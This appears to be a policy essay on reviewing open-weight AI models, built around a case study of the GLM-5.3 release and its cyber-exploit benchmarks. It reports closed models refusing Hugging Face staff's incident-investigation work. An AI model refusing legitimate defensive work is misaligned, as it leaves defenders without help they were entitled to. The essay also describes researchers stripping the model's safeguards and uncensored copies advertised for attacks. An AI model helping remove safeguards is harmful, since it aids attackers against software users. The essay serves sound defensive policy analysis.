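One argument for extending reviews to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them once they are released. Open models also trail closed ones by only months in cyber ability, so a capability that a review keeps out of a closed product could soon be available to download. The burden of review could be small, because few developers can train a base model that strong. Root programs show that close scrutiny is practical with only dozens of organizations to examine.

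Opponents of a review fear that whoever runs it will control who may compete. The CAs that founded the CA/Browser Forum wanted to get rid of cheaper rivals, and makers of closed models would benefit if a review delayed free alternatives. In an open letter he co-wrote in the summer of 2026, Huang argues that open models improve security and let countries and institutions run AI on their own terms. NVIDIA profits from selling chips to those users, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July intrusion, closed models refused much of the work, so the staff needed an open one. A review that blocked such a model would also do harm, which would be hard to see because nobody can count the attacks that defenders failed to stop.

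Reviewing only the most capable base models would partly answer this objection. The reviewer should neither sell nor host models, and it should decide by a deadline, publish its reasons and be subject to independent appeal. Root programs meet only some of these conditions. Hugging Face alone adds about 2,500 new models a day, so reviewing every derivative would be impractical. The review of a base model should therefore include an attempt to remove its safeguards.

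Foreign releases remain the hardest problem. If a Chinese developer has already published an equally capable model, blocking an American one would protect few people and could push users toward the Chinese model. A reviewer should therefore ask how much a release would add to what people can already download. The answer may change within weeks, so a refusal should expire unless the reviewer renews it.

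## One release followed through every mechanism: GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks. The model had become better at exploiting security flaws than the company expected, and Z.ai wanted to test it further and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

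### From the announcement to the October removal

The delay applied only to the weights. Customers could use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers from the first day, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28 under a custom license. The license lets people run the model, fine-tune it and use it commercially, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). It requires a security review only for organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, so the requirement doesn't cover a small hosting firm or a criminal with a private copy.

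GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model, has an MIT license with no such condition. Z.ai had already released its weights when The Batch published its article, but the larger model's weights were still unavailable.

By September 6, Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card showed 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tunes and 37 quantized copies. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that modified versions appeared within days of the release. Some had no safeguards, including the one Hugging Face removed in early October, which was advertised for attacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader's other version, which stayed up, only requires users to accept conditions before downloading it.

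### What the tests measured

Z.ai's best-known result is GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error. The model had one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, with no time limit and no web search. Z.ai removed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access so the model couldn't look up the answers.

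That score was slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai listed for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5. The difference is about 11 tasks, which could easily be chance. A high score also doesn't mean a model can find new flaws at the same rate. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the original CyberGym study produced 759 crashes, of which people confirmed only nine as previously unknown vulnerabilities.

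Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill. ExploitBench tests this skill on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and divides each attack into milestones. Three organizations, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran GLM-5.3 on this benchmark and published very different results.

| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
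|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Milestones reached, combining three runs | 54.4% | 78.0% for Mythos 5 |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% for the best US model |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, counting every attempt | 12% | 14% for Claude Mythos Preview |

The 12% comes from Anthropic's September 29 study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, though the 50 successes may have involved the same few flaws.

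Anthropic's result looks more alarming than CAISI's partly because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced five months earlier. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models, so the two findings are compatible.

Anthropic also tested the models on 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on none. In a less formal test, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

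Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people consider a cheap open competitor dangerous, but others found similar results. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

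The evidence on safeguards comes mainly from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. After they removed the safeguards, the model complied every time. These tests were separate from ExploitBench and show that the altered model will attempt whatever it is asked. The 12% figure is the share of browser exploit attempts that work.

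Z.ai had described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training. A government that reviewed only new base models would therefore have missed the increase in hacking ability. Reviewers should also test a leading developer's major updates, even when the base model stays the same.

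### What attackers already had

GLM-5.3 seems to have given attackers something new. In July, US and UK government testers found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, couldn't run code of its choice on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

However, the model is hard to run. It has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the minimum memory as 217 gigabytes. A user also needs software that lets the model run commands and read files. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software (*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

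According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but five weeks is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### What two weeks could and couldn't achieve

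A staged release gives some people access to a model before others. For open weights, this is the equivalent of telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Trusted defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers can run it without supervision. But unlike a software maker who has been told what to repair, the defenders must first find out which software is at risk.

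Z.ai had begun that work before the announcement. With two Chinese universities and several Chinese security companies, it found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Some of the flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says 1,097 were medium to high severity. On August 14, Z.ai also opened a disclosure site and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

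Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but it is very little time for 269 projects with an average of nine flaws each. If Z.ai had reported all the flaws on August 14, Google Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired on November 12, 76 days after the weights came out on August 28. Z.ai may have reported some earlier. But an attacker who ran GLM-5.3 on the same software would probably find some of the same flaws, so any project still working on its fixes was at greater risk once the weights were out.

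Closed models gave defenders a much longer head start than Z.ai's delay did. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview in April, and by the time of the September study they had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Z.ai's delay added roughly a tenth to AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. But many maintainers of small open-source projects had no access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai's offer to scan their code may have mattered more to them than the delay.

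The two weeks also gave Z.ai time to test GLM-5.3's safeguards and train the model to refuse more requests. The model card describes Z.ai's hacking tests in detail but gives no results for the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell from it what the extra work achieved. Anthropic's results suggest the work didn't make the safeguards hard to remove. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

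The early release of GLM-5.3 Flash left another gap. Anthropic found that Flash could turn a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, that would have cost $20.40. A staged release should cover all models in a family that have the relevant ability.

A developer could also make the release depend on results instead of a date. It could wait until outsiders have tried to remove the safeguards and published what they found, and until makers of the most important affected software have shipped urgent fixes. Small security teams would then wait longer for a model they could run themselves, and Z.ai argues that these teams shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers. Access through Z.ai's servers would meet some of their needs in the meantime.

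### Applying the four mechanisms

The table estimates what would have changed if each of four mechanisms had worked well. These judgments are our own.

| Mechanism | What would have changed | For whom | What would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher verification | Users could have checked who made a file and what its maker said it came from | People and companies running quantized copies | Others would have removed the safeguards and shared the result |
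| Upload review | Versions advertised for attacks would have come down sooner | Potential victims of less skilled attackers | Skilled attackers would have altered their own copies |
| Flaw reporting | Z.ai could have learned how weak the safeguards were before the release | Potential victims, if Z.ai had then waited | No report could have changed copies people already had |
| Retirement | New users would have got a safer version by default | Ordinary users and companies | Attackers would have kept the old version or found another copy |

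#### Publisher verification

A signature from Z.ai would prove that someone had the original files. But the original model is too large for most people's machines, and 37 of the 40 derivatives listed in early September were quantized copies. The makers of those copies would have to sign them too before a trusted-publisher list could help a company choose among them.

Someone who wanted to avoid attention could name GLM-5.2 as the parent of a GLM-5.3 derivative. Since the two models share a base, an ancestry test might match the derivative to both. The hub would have to check which model was closer, probably by looking for the changes Z.ai made between the two versions.

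#### Upload review

A malware scan can't limit misuse, so Hugging Face would have had to review the derivatives. This looks manageable for a single important release, because one person could have examined all 40 derivatives listed by September 6. Hugging Face could have used Z.ai's two-week delay to decide which kinds it would refuse and assign someone to check new ones.

The only known removal came about five weeks after the release, and a well-organized group could have downloaded the original on the first day.

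#### Flaw reporting

Reports about GLM-5.3's own safeguards would have been most useful before August 28. If Anthropic's researchers or someone else had tested the weights during the delay, Z.ai could have postponed the release. A month later, the same findings could help Z.ai improve its hosted service and its next model, and warn defenders. Attackers probably learned little from them, since altered versions were already online.

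Flaws that GLM-5.3 finds in other software can be reported in the ordinary way. But ExploitBench and the test with Flash both used known flaws, which suggests that GLM-5.3 makes the patch gap more dangerous. Faster browser updates therefore protect people from attacks that use GLM-5.3, even if nobody can control the model.

#### Retirement

If Z.ai released a version with stronger safeguards, it could immediately make that the default download and switch its own service over. A company that uses GLM-5.3 for programming would have little reason to refuse the update if the new version worked as well. Attackers would switch only if the new version were more capable and they could remove its safeguards as easily as the current version's.
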